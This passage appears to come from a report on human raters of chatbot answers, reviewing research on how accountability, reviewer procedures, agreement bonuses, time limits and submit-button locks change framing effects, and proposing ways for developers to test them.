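Raters who expect to explain their verdict to someone else have to think about what that person might object to, while raters who write their reasons in private can stop at the first one that sounds good. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on this kind of accountability, but most of them concern errors other than framing effects, so much of the evidence is indirect.

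### The conditions for more careful thought

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a review of this research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to a reviewer whose views they don't know. The reviewer should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgments. Ordinary supervision seldom meets all these conditions. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

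Each condition removes an easier way to satisfy the reviewer. Raters who know what the reviewer thinks can just agree, and raters who have already given a verdict can put their effort into defending it. If the reviewer seems to have no good reason to ask, raters may do the minimum. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that small changes in wording affect how people take such a request. "Help us to understand why you see things as you do" sounds curious, while "justify your views" sounds like an accusation. Patil and colleagues expect worse results when a review treats people as lazy or incompetent, though researchers have yet to test most of these signals.

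In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested how accountability affects people who know their audience's views or have already taken a position. They asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. One group answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their opinions to a liberal participant, a conservative participant, or one whose views they weren't told. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half did so afterwards.

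Coders scored the thoughts for "integrative complexity" from 1 (a single consideration) to 7 (several considerations with complex links between them). The attitude scale also ran from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more liberal positions.

| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
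| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and did not know the listener's views, had the most complex thoughts. Those who knew the listener's views moved their own position towards them. This shift appeared only among people who wrote before stating a position, and it shrank when the researchers took the content of their thoughts into account. People therefore seem to have considered the issues from the listener's side and partly persuaded themselves, rather than merely flattering the listener, so a rater who conforms to a reviewer may be sincere.

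Accountable people who had already stated a position wrote down simpler thoughts than anonymous people did, as if they were preparing a defence. This suggests that a reviewer will learn little about a rater's doubts from reasons collected after the verdict. It does not show that the accountable people took their positions carelessly, because they had known from the start that they would have to explain themselves.

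Even the group with the most complex thinking averaged only about 2 on a 7-point scale. The political questions had no right answers, so this experiment could not show that complex thought is more accurate. Other experiments suggest that it sometimes is. In 1983, Tetlock found that accountability eliminated the primacy effect, in which early evidence counts for too much, in a legal decision task. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) adapted that experiment for professional regulators, who had to judge a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Those who expected to explain themselves took longer, remembered the facts more accurately and did not give too much weight to the latest evidence. This result from professionals is useful support because, by one count, 83% of accountability experiments took place in laboratories and 73% used students.

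However, professionals also conform. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Errors related to framing

Igou and Bless provide the most direct evidence on framing, and they found that accountability can enlarge the effect. In 1992, Simonson and Nye found that accountability made people less susceptible to the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with a failing plan because of what one has already spent on it. But many of the participants were business students, and business courses teach people to ignore sunk costs. They may already have known which answer a critical reviewer would respect, and accountability may only have given them a reason to apply the rule.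 Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability has no effect on errors that come purely from not knowing a formal rule, since people can't apply a rule they have never learned, however hard they think.

Accountability can make other errors worse. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better option more popular. For example, students chose between a cheap beer and a more expensive one of higher quality. Some of them also saw a third beer that matched the second in quality but cost even more. Hardly anyone should want the third beer, and it doesn't help students judge whether the second beer's extra quality is worth the money. But it gives them a reason to choose the second beer, which is clearly better than the third.

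Simonson had 372 students make 12 such choices between products. He promised some of them confidentiality and told the others that a booklet would list their choices by name, that their class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify them. Among students promised confidentiality, 67% chose the more expensive beer when the third option made it look good, and 57% chose it when the third option favoured the cheap one. Among accountable students, the figures were 87% and 53%. Averaged over the two beers and two cars in the test, the third option shifted choices by about 24 points among students promised confidentiality and 41 points among accountable students.

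Simonson attributes the difference to people choosing what they can defend. Accountable students did not know how much their classmates cared about price or quality, but everyone would accept that one beer was better than another of equal quality and higher price. He argues that this uncertainty led them to rely on a reason that was safe but irrelevant. Simonson also predicted that accountability would strengthen the compromise effect, in which an option gains popularity by being in the middle. It did so in a pilot study of 147 students but not in the main study, where the compromise effect was only 2.6 points larger among accountable students, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

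Later evidence is mixed on whether accountability strengthens the attraction effect, but does not suggest that it weakens it. Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, had 242 business students choose a job for themselves or a candidate for a company. In the comparison group, 68% chose the option that the inferior one was meant to make more attractive, compared with the half or so expected without an attraction effect. Among students who expected a graduate student to evaluate their written explanation, 76% chose it, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Only 49% of the accountable students later said they had expected to explain their choice, so the experiment may have underestimated the effect of truly expecting to do so.

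A third group read a short warning that they might later regret their choice, and only 41% of them chose the favoured option. Connolly and colleagues suggest that people accept weaker reasons when they have to convince others than when they have to convince themselves. In their written accounts, 38% of accountable students mentioned that the favoured option beat the inferior one, compared with 14% of those who read about regret. They wrote these accounts after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. A sentence about regret is easy to add to a rating task and is worth testing on framed items. But neither job was objectively better, so we don't know whether the warning would also affect the merit gap.

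### When more thought uses the wrong information

Accountability can increase error even when people know about the review in advance and don't know the reviewer's views. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked students to predict the grade average of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read details that other students had judged useless for this prediction, such as that he was cheerful and played tennis a few times a month. Irrelevant details usually make people's predictions less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

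Some participants expected the researchers to interview them later about the information they had used, while the others answered in confidence. The table shows how much higher participants predicted Robert's grade average would be if he studied 31 hours rather than 3. These differences are calculated from the published means.

| Information about Robert | In confidence | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
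| Hours of study only | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| Hours and irrelevant details | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Hours and facts pointing the same way | 1.34 | 1.56 |
| Hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.35 | 0.15 |

This difference is close to a merit gap. The irrelevant details cut it by nearly half among people who answered confidentially and by more than four fifths among accountable people. Accountable participants made more extreme predictions when they had more facts pointing the same way, so accountability did not just make people cautious. They used all the details they were given. One participant thought Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability and so predicted poor grades, while another thought his tennis showed energy and predicted good ones. A second task, about whether a patient was likely to be a child abuser, gave similar results.

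One could object that people reasonably assume an experimenter mentions details for a purpose, although the instructions warned participants that the information might not be useful. Chatbot answers also contain many details unrelated to their quality, such as a friendly opening or a neat list, and a rater who feels obliged to consider everything may give weight to them all.

Accountability therefore tends to help when people have overlooked something relevant and would find it by thinking more. It does nothing when they lack a rule they need, and it tends to do harm when thinking more leads them to irrelevant material or a convenient excuse. A framing effect could belong to any of these cases. If a rater reads "85% survive" and doesn't work out that 15% die, anticipating an objection might prompt them to do so. If the answer omits the usual survival rate, the rater has to guess it, and accountability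 may lead them to build a more elaborate argument on a guess that the wording suggested.

Accountability may also shift verdicts without changing how much they depend on wording. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites experiments in which accountability made people more averse to risk and ambiguity. An accountable rater might therefore favour an answer that recommends the sure option, whether the answer describes outcomes as lives saved or as deaths. Approval of that answer would rise in both frames, and the gap between them could stay the same.

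### Answering for the process or the outcome

A reviewer can ask how a rater reached a verdict or only whether the verdict was right. Psychologists call these process accountability and outcome accountability. In most laboratory studies, process accountability worked better. Patil and colleagues list several benefits, including less attachment to sunk costs and probability estimates that better matched how often events occurred. But experimenters usually did not tell participants what counted as a good process, though they did tell those accountable for outcomes how they would be scored. The advantage may therefore come from not knowing the reviewer's standards. In an annotation project that publishes its guidelines, raters know the standards and can write what the guidelines reward.

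*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a large field experiment that found the opposite ranking. In a ten-month tournament, 1,850 people forecast the answers to up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All the forecasters had the same training. One group was held accountable for accuracy, another for the quality of their method, and a third for both equally. Half of each method score came from activity, such as the number of forecasts and links to sources, and half from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations.

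Chang and colleagues averaged each group's forecasts and measured the error with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. The group that answered for outcomes scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. A separate comparison suggested that outcome accountability was also better than none (0.282 against 0.411), but the groups were not well matched. Process accountability did, however, produce explanations that were more useful to other forecasters.

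Tournament participants earned rewards for finding out what worked in a changing world, and they regularly learned when they had been wrong. Fact-checking is somewhat similar, because a developer can establish whether a dose was correct. But when raters choose the more helpful of two sound answers, no later event shows whether they chose correctly. A developer who wants to hold them accountable for that outcome can only compare their choice with another person's.

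Job performance ratings are the closest workplace equivalent to annotation, because one person scores another's work. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* cites Harari and Rudolph's 2017 meta-analysis of such ratings as evidence that accountability can improve accuracy. It also cites *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), in which 247 students watched a videotaped workplace simulation and rated performance. Hall (2015), however, lists flawed performance evaluations among the known harms of accountability. As with written reasons, even a reliable gain in accuracy would not show that the framing gap had shrunk.

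### Paying for agreement

Developers often pay a bonus when a rater's verdict matches a reviewer's. The rater then earns most by giving whichever verdict the reviewer is more likely to give, and the rater's own opinion matters only as a clue to what the reviewer will think.

Suppose a batch contains equally good answers about medical treatments, half using survival rates and half using death rates. The reviewer approves 60% of the answers with survival rates and 40% of those with death rates. A rater with the same tendencies who judges each answer independently will match the reviewer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If the rater notices the pattern and approves every answer with a survival rate and rejects every answer with a death rate, the match rate rises to 60%. The bonus for matching the reviewer has then turned the reviewer's 20-point framing gap into a 100-point gap in the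 rater's data.

Real answers differ in quality, so raters who pay attention to quality will usually agree with a competent reviewer more often than those who look only at wording. But on close calls, wording may be the best available clue to the reviewer's judgment. Raters can use it without cynically trying to please the reviewer, because they can unconsciously learn a reviewer's preferences from that person's corrections.

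The developer cannot detect a growing framing effect from the agreement rate, the usual measure of quality, because both can rise together. If the rater and the reviewer become more sensitive to wording, and each approves 80% of answers with survival rates and 20% of those with death rates, their agreement rises from 52% to 68% while each one's framing gap triples to 60 percentage points.

The developer can expose a shared frame by giving the reviewer the other version of the answer. The rater and reviewer would then agree 48% of the time in the original example and 32% after both became more sensitive to framing, so a stronger framing effect would produce more disagreement. Alternatively, the reviewer can read a version that states both the survival rate and the death rate. Someone has to write and check these versions, so this is practical for a sample of items and for frames that the developer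 already suspects. If the developer chooses the reviewer's version at random and doesn't tell raters which one it is, raters will also find it harder to predict the reviewer's verdict from the wording.

### Audits and discussion between raters

Audits compare a rater's verdicts with gold answers that experts have settled in advance, so they don't need a live reviewer. They work well for planted errors that anyone can check, such as an invented reference. For matters of opinion, the gold answer is only a reviewer's earlier verdict, and it may include that reviewer's reaction to the wording. It is better to have the experts agree on the facts first, then word each gold item in two ways and give each rater one version at random. The correct verdict is the same for both versions, so a rater who follows the wording would lose points on at least one.

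Audit scores for individual raters are very imprecise. If 5% of a rater's 200 items are gold items, the score depends on ten verdicts, and a rater whose true accuracy is 80% will often score 70% or 90%. Cutting someone's pay on such evidence is unfair and encourages raters to look for safe verdicts. Raters may also manipulate their scores. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar problem at the food company Heinz, where managers whose bonuses depended on annual earnings growth changed the timing of shipments to make growth look steady. Raters who can choose their items can protect their scores by skipping difficult ones, so the software should assign the items.

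Another approach makes raters answerable to each other. Cicero, a crowdsourcing system that Quanze Chen, Jonathan Bragg and colleagues introduced in 2018, paired workers who disagreed, had them argue in a live chat, and then let them change their answers. This improved accuracy on difficult tasks with known answers. An opponent can point out a fact the other worker missed, or question a vague reason that would go unchallenged in a text box. But two raters who read the same wording may argue at length without mentioning the alternative framing, which is less likely if they saw different frames. When the answer can't be checked, the more confident or fluent rater may win the argument.

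### When the reviewer should read the reasons

In a second-stage review, another person decides whether to accept the rater's verdict. Reading the rater's reasons first saves time and can help the reviewer find a mistake, but it can also pass on the rater's view of the item. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured how much written reasons sway people even on questions of common sense. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from two tests, one about social situations and the other about everyday knowledge, and used the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. People rated the plausibility of each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading an argument for it, an argument against it, or both. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the arguments. An earlier project had collected ratings of the same answers without arguments.

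The next table gives the difference between the mean ratings of correct and wrong answers, which is the merit gap in this task.

| Arguments shown | Social situations | General common sense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument made people worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Arguments against an answer lowered the ratings of correct answers most, by more than a point. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but slightly lowered those of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for the obvious, readers start to wonder why it needs an argument. Showing both sides did not restore the original gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers, perhaps because one argument on each side makes a settled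 question look open. The arguments also swayed the 17 language models that rated the same answers, so a developer can't assume that a model would be a more independent reviewer.

These results probably exaggerate the danger of reading a human rater's reasons. GPT-4o had to argue for and against every answer, while a rater usually defends a verdict they believe, and such verdicts are right more often than not. The ratings without arguments also came from an earlier study, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the effect. But the experiment shows that a plausible paragraph can sway people's judgment on questions they could easily answer on their own. If the paragraph relies on the frame, as raters' reasons often do, a reviewer who reads it first may approve a biased verdict, and that approval may be counted as independent confirmation.

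The reviewer should therefore judge the item before seeing the rater's verdict or reasons, and the software should save that judgment. The reviewer can then read the reasons and record a second judgment. If second judgments agree with the rater much more often than first judgments do, the developer can check whether the rater had found real errors or was merely persuasive. The planted errors help with this check, because useful reasons should lead the reviewer to catch more of them.

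This order has its own risk, since people tend to defend positions they have committed to. Reviewers should be free to change their first judgment without justifying the change, and a third person should settle any remaining disagreement. Hiding the rater's name and past scores keeps the reviewer from deferring to the rater's reputation.

### Setting up and testing the review

Before showing any items, a developer could tell raters: "After some of these, we will ask what you considered. We have no preferred answer and are interested in how you decided." This has to be true, because raters who work for weeks will discover whether anyone ever asks and, if the same person always asks, what that person prefers. The developer should hold these conversations regularly, rotate the reviewers, and have them ask about verdicts they agree with as well as those they don't. If reviewers raise only the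 verdicts they dislike, raters will learn from each conversation what to say next time.

A test of this procedure should compare three groups: raters who expect no review, raters who expect a reviewer whose views they don't know, and raters who have seen the reviewer's verdicts on earlier items. All three groups rate framed pairs and planted errors. Afterwards, the raters report whether they had expected to explain themselves, because review can't have its full effect on raters who don't believe it will happen. If the framing gap is smaller than in the no-review group only when the reviewer's views are unknown, the benefit depends on keeping those views hidden, which may be hard to do for long.

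The test should also include sound and flawed answers with and without a few irrelevant details, such as a compliment to the user or a remark about the history of a drug. Suppose these details cut the merit gap from 30 points to 25 among raters who expect no review, and from 34 to 20 among those who expect one. A test with only plain answers would make review look like an improvement, but review would worsen the ratings of answers that contain such details, as most real answers do.

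## Enforcing time to think

Raters who expect a review may still rush, and a rushed rater may not read the whole answer. A developer can remove time pressure by dropping deadlines and changing how raters earn their pay, but a rater without a deadline may still answer in two seconds. The developer can also lock the submit button until a minimum time has passed, though raters may spend the wait on another website. A third option is to leave a long gap, such as an hour, between reading an item and judging it, in which case the rater works partly from memory. Most of the evidence concerns time pressure, and much of it comes from comparing people's ordinary pace with very short deadlines.

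### Deciding within a second

Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, gave students a sum of money, such as $78, and asked them to choose between a sure option, worded as either "Keep $20" or "Lose $58", and a gamble with a 26% chance of keeping all the money and a 74% chance of losing it all. Both options had the same average payoff, and the screen showed each as a pie chart. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered study and tracked participants' eye movements.

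The table shows how often people gambled. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Experiment | Time limit | Sure option worded as a gain | Sure option worded as a loss | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, first (195 people) | None | 40% | 59% | 19 |
| | 1 second | 31% | 65% | 34 |
| Guo, second (13 people) | None | 54% | 66% | 13 |
| | 1.25 seconds | 49% | 68% | 18 |
| Guo, third (52 people) | 3 seconds | 58% | 62% | 4 |
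| | 1 second | 51% | 65% | 14 |
| Roberts (45 people) | None | 52% | 64% | 12 |
| | 1 second | 34% | 64% | 30 |

The framing gap was wider under the tighter time limit in every experiment. In Guo and colleagues' first experiment, the instructions also differed between conditions: most students read "Maximize your money" when they had unlimited time and "Respond quickly" when their time was limited. The second experiment gave everyone the goal of winning points worth real money, and the gap still widened.

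Guo and colleagues interpret these results with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, emotional reactions from slower, deliberate reasoning. If the fast reactions cause framing effects, a deadline should enlarge them by cutting off the reasoning that would correct them. But in the third experiment, students with a three-second limit took only 1.4 seconds to answer on average, compared with 0.7 seconds under the one-second limit, and their gap was 10 points smaller. It seems unlikely that they did much careful reasoning in the additional 0.7 seconds.

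Roberts and colleagues' eye-tracking data suggest that people used the extra time to look at the other option. With a one-second limit, people decided after looking at only one option on 54% of trials, compared with 12% with no limit. They rarely chose an option they had not looked at. The wording also affected where they looked first, because the pie charts for gains and losses had different shades that people could see out of the corner of an eye. When the sure option was a gain, they looked at it first on 58% of trials without a limit and 68% with one, and many then took it without looking at the gamble. When the sure option was a loss, the limit hardly changed where they looked first and did not change how often they gambled.

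When people had unlimited time and looked at both options, which one they saw first had no detectable influence on their choice. Under a time limit, those who looked at both tended to choose the second. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry accepted the first option if it looked good enough and looked at the second only if it didn't. In 2026, Gong, Wang and Ma also found that time pressure reduced how much people looked at and strengthened the framing effect.

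This evidence doesn't fully establish that incomplete viewing caused the wider gap, because the researchers controlled the time limit but not where people looked, and people may look first at the option they already favour. Incomplete viewing would still explain why a second or two made such a difference, and why the limit changed choices only in the frame where it also changed where people looked first. It also implies that extra time stops helping once people have seen everything. A 12-point gap remained even with unlimited time.

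A rater comparing two chatbot answers faces a similar problem over a longer period. If the first answer opens with "85% of patients survive", a hurried rater may approve it without reading a warning in its last paragraph or the other answer. Extra time helps if the rater uses it to read both answers in full.

### When more time leaves the effect or enlarges it

Other experiments found that less time made people's choices depend less on whether they faced gains or losses. Guo and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Svenson and Benson, in which a 40-second limit reduced framing effects in the disease problem and in choices between lotteries. In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011) found that people who took risks to avoid losses became cautious under time pressure, while their caution about gains did not change. Wegier and Spaniol (2015) also found that time pressure made people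 less willing to gamble on losses when they read a description of the odds.

These last two studies are only indirect evidence about framing, because they compared gambles over actual gains with gambles over actual losses. Losing $5 is worse than gaining $5, so someone who treats the two differently isn't necessarily being inconsistent.

Almeida and Rodrigues (2025), in *Of two minds*, asked each person to make only one risky decision. Time limits did not change people's attitudes to risk, and the usual shift between gains and losses appeared only among people who had ample time and an instruction to reflect. Almeida and Rodrigues conclude that framing effects come from thinking that people do only when they have enough time, which is almost the reverse of the dual-process explanation. However, a shift in only one group is weak evidence of a difference between groups, especially with one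 choice per person.

In studies by Igou and Bless, more thought enlarged framing effects only when people had to fill gaps in the scenario. This suggests that reflection might do harm because people fill those gaps with facts that fit the wording. In *On undesirable consequences of thinking*, they conclude that a frame's role depends on how ambiguous the problem is and how people think about it, as well as how much they think.

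A developer can use this to predict when extra time will help. Suppose an answer says early on that 85% of patients survive, and later that 15% die within five years and that the usual death rate is 10%. A rater with more time can find the less favourable facts. If the answer gives only the survival rate, the rater has nothing more to read and may use the time to imagine a reassuring context, so the developer should add the missing facts before adding time.

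### Pictures, text and the length of the deadline

Roberts and colleagues propose that the format of the options could partly explain why studies conflict. Time pressure has tended to increase framing effects when researchers used pictures and to reduce them when they used more text. People in a hurry can take in a coloured chart at a glance, so they may attend to it first and neglect the rest. With text, they may not read enough for the wording to affect them.

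The explanation is plausible, but the studies differ in other ways. Guo and colleagues used pie charts, a limit of about one second and hundreds of choices per person, while Svenson and Benson used a limit of 40 seconds. One second may be too short to see both options, but 40 seconds is long enough to read the disease problem and still have time to think. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to present the same choices as charts and as text, and set the deadline for each format to the same fraction of the time people normally take with it.

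Most chatbot answers are text, so the pie-chart experiments are a poor guide to how large an effect longer deadlines will have. But a rater can see features such as length, headings and bold type without reading the answer. If one answer has "85% survive" in bold and another has "15% die" in an ordinary paragraph, a rushed rater may react more like Roberts and colleagues' participants than like someone reading plain text. A developer can test this by showing the same framed answers with and without formatting.

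### Making people wait

Removing a deadline and imposing a wait are easy to confuse because both give people more time than a deadline does. In *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017) ran four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Participants chose between a sure amount of money and a gamble with equal chances of a larger amount or nothing. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, and others had to wait before answering, for 7 seconds in the first two experiments and 20 seconds in the other two.

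Across all four experiments, people who had to wait gambled on gains 67% of the time, versus 61% for people with the time limit. On losses, they gambled 46% of the time, versus 53%. In most of these choices, gambling had the better average result for gains, and the sure option had the better average result for losses. People who had to wait therefore chose the option with the better average more often, which is similar to having a larger merit gap.

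The fourth experiment is more useful to a developer considering a locked button because it included a group who could answer at their own pace. Each group had 202 people.

| Condition | Gambled on gains | Gambled on losses | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-second limit | 59.5% | 45.3% | 14 |
| No time rule | 64.1% | 45.4% | 19 |
| 20-second wait | 59.4% | 39.5% | 20 |

Compared with people who answered at their own pace, those who had to wait gambled about 5 points less on gains and 6 points less on losses. Waiting made people more cautious in general and hardly changed the difference between gains and losses. This experiment used actual gains and losses, so it doesn't measure a framing gap. The combined results from all four experiments compare waiting with a 7-second limit, so they would mislead a developer whose raters currently have no deadline.

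Kirchler and colleagues found better evidence that waiting makes people more accurate and more consistent. In the fourth experiment, participants also chose between two bowls of jellybeans. The larger bowl held more winning beans, but the smaller bowl gave a better chance of winning. Among people with the time limit, 34% chose the larger bowl, compared with 28% of those with no time rule and 18% of those who had to wait. In the gambling tasks, people who had to wait were also less likely to switch back and forth between the gamble and the sure amount as that amount changed. Across the experiments, 3–15% of those who had to wait did this, compared with 17–29% of those with the limit. If a delay reduces noise in ratings, it may enlarge the framing gap as well as the merit gap.

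There is less evidence on long gaps between reading and judging. Sieck and Yates combined a 50-minute wait with written reasons, so the effect of the wait can't be separated out. Raters might forget the exact wording during a long gap, but they might also forget an error, such as a wrong dose, and keep the favourable impression the wording gave them. If they reread the answer before judging it, they see the frame again. A long gap is therefore harder to justify than a short lock on the submit button, and a developer who tries a long gap should check whether raters still catch planted errors.

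### Waiting in paid work

A locked button reduces the incentive to rush, because clicking early no longer saves time, but the rater can still save effort by not reading. *Now Check Your Input* (Gould, Cox and colleagues, 2016) tested short lockouts that made people pause before confirming what they had entered. In the laboratory, lockouts encouraged people to check their entries, and more so when they were longer. On a crowdsourcing platform, longer lockouts led workers to switch to other activities, which made the lockouts less effective.

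Most raters work unsupervised, often with other tasks open. *Diminished control in crowdsourcing* (2016) found signs that workers who switched tasks more often also performed worse. It also reports that a prompt to stay focused, shown only after the software detected multitasking, reduced switching. A developer could combine such a prompt with a short lock without adding an interruption for raters who are already reading.

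Neither paper tested framed answers. A person checking an entry can compare it with something definite, such as a number on a form, but a rater who rereads "85% survive" may find nothing to correct. Lockouts are therefore more likely to help raters catch copying mistakes and overlooked facts than reconsider a frame.

### What logged times can show

Rating software can record when each item appears and when the rater submits a verdict. The time between the two is the most the rater could have spent reading. A verdict submitted three seconds after a 400-word answer appears is strong evidence that the rater didn't read it, but a rater who takes three minutes may have read carefully or been interrupted. Guo and colleagues caution against concluding from speed alone that a choice was intuitive, because response times vary for many reasons.

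Speed did not predict agreement in a recent labelling project. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The median time between submissions fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Agreement also fell, from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. But the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off. The students also took nearly the same time on tweets where all three agreed as on tweets where they disagreed.

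This is weak evidence that raters of chatbot answers can safely hurry. A 16-word tweet takes about four seconds to read, so even the faster students usually had time to finish. Difficult tweets may also take longer and cause more disagreement, which could hide a benefit from spending longer on any one tweet. Agreement also doesn't measure the framing gap or the merit gap.

Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement was much more strongly related to when the students did the work. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. They suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and apply similar standards. But the students also worked closest together in the early batches, before agreement declined, so the two explanations are hard to separate. It is also surprising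 that three people working independently would label 901 of the same tweets within a minute of one another. The students could not see each other's labels in the software, but they may have worked in the same room and discussed some tweets. Scheduling raters together could therefore increase agreement without improving their verdicts.

The same study looked for "autopilot" labelling by measuring runs of identical labels. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. This increase does not by itself show that attention declined, because over 80% of the tweets were negative or neutral, and the final mix of labels would produce an average run of about 1.6 even in random order. A batch with more neutral tweets would have longer runs even if the students stayed equally attentive. Before treating a run as suspicious, a developer should compare it with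 what the batch's mix of labels would produce by chance. Randomising the order of items separately for each rater also prevents a run of similar items from looking like carelessness.

### Pay and working conditions

Pay per item creates time pressure even when there is no deadline. If a comparison pays 50 cents, a rater who skims and submits after 40 seconds earns $45 an hour, while one who spends three minutes reading and comparing earns $10. Asking both to take their time won't change that incentive. A developer can pay by the hour or set a rate for each item based on the time careful raters need. Hourly pay removes the reward for haste but can reward slowness, so long logged times become even weaker evidence of careful work. The Setswana annotators earned an hourly rate and still sped up, perhaps because they became more practised.

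Other conditions may affect raters. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that the fifth batch coincided with coursework deadlines and tests, and the seventh with end-of-semester preparation. Academic pressure may explain why the students spread their work over more days, although the study did not measure how pressured they felt.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit of how working conditions change raters' preferences. They hypothesise that prolonged strain makes raters favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. One of their five predictions is that this preference will grow as raters see more distressing content, but only a developer with data on individual raters could test this. Another is that the resulting difference between models will be greatest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and smallest on neutral requests for information.

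The audit would reconstruct sessions and breaks from timestamps and estimate exposure from the recent share of sensitive prompts. It would also check whether verdicts change suddenly when a developer updates a rubric or a vendor changes its policies. If verdicts stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and rubric changes, that would count against the hypothesis. The predictions remain untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that direct evidence from people who rank chatbot answers is limited.

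None of the five predictions concerns framing, but a developer could use the same records to study it. If the software places framed pairs and planted errors at random points in each session, the developer can compare the framing gap and the merit gap between the first and last hours. If the framing gap widens and the merit gap narrows late in the session, that would be a reason to shorten sessions or add breaks. A minimum time for each item would do little about fatigue and could make it worse by lengthening the working day.

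### Setting a minimum time

A minimum time should follow from how much the rater has to read:

minimum seconds = 60 × words on the screen / reading speed in words per minute.

Suppose an item has 600 words: a 60-word question and two 270-word answers. A typical adult reads English prose at about 240 words a minute, so would need 150 seconds to read everything once. Locking the verdict button for that long would hold up many honest raters who read faster. If fast but attentive readers manage 400 words a minute, the minimum is 90 seconds. The lock should block only verdicts given too quickly for the rater to have read everything, so most raters should still be reading when the button unlocks.

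The developer can estimate the fast reading speed in a pilot by having raters read sample answers and then testing them on a fact from the last paragraph. One reasonable choice is the 90th percentile of speed among raters who pass the test. Code, tables and unfamiliar languages need their own estimates. If a rater has already read the question with an earlier item, its words shouldn't count again.

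The software should calculate the minimum time for each item from its length. With a fixed lock of 60 seconds, a fast reader would finish a 100-word item in 15 seconds and wait another 45, but on a 1,000-word item the button would unlock after they had read only 400 words.

A lock also adds working time. If 3,000 of 10,000 comparisons would otherwise take 40 seconds each, raising them to 90 seconds adds about 42 hours. The developer should pay for this time, because a lock with an unchanged rate per item cuts fast raters' hourly pay. Unlocking the button once the rater has scrolled through both answers may be cheaper, but scrolling doesn't prove that the rater has read them.

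### Signs that raters are only waiting

The first sign to look for is a cluster of submissions just after the button unlocks. If 30% of verdicts took less than 90 seconds before the developer introduced the lock, and 30% now arrive between 90 and 93 seconds, the same raters are probably submitting as soon as they can. Some may have finished reading early, so the cluster alone isn't a reason to reject their work. The evidence is stronger if they don't scroll through long answers, or if they leave the page when the wait begins and return as it ends. The software only needs to record that a rater left the page, not which other sites they visited.

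A better test is for the developer to plant errors in long answers, some near the beginning and others near the end. If the lock makes people read further, they should catch more of the late errors. If they don't, they are probably waiting without reading, and a longer lock would waste more of their time.

The developer can test the lock's effect on framing in a similar way. Raters work with no lock, a lock based on reading speed, or no lock but an instruction to read both answers completely. Some framed answers state the balancing fact, such as the death rate, in the last paragraph, while others omit it. If the lock narrows the framing gap only for answers that contain the fact, the framing effect is likely caused by raters stopping before the end. If the lock widens the gap for answers that omit the fact, raters may be using the extra time to fill in the missing information from the frame.

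## Replacing the overall verdict with a rubric

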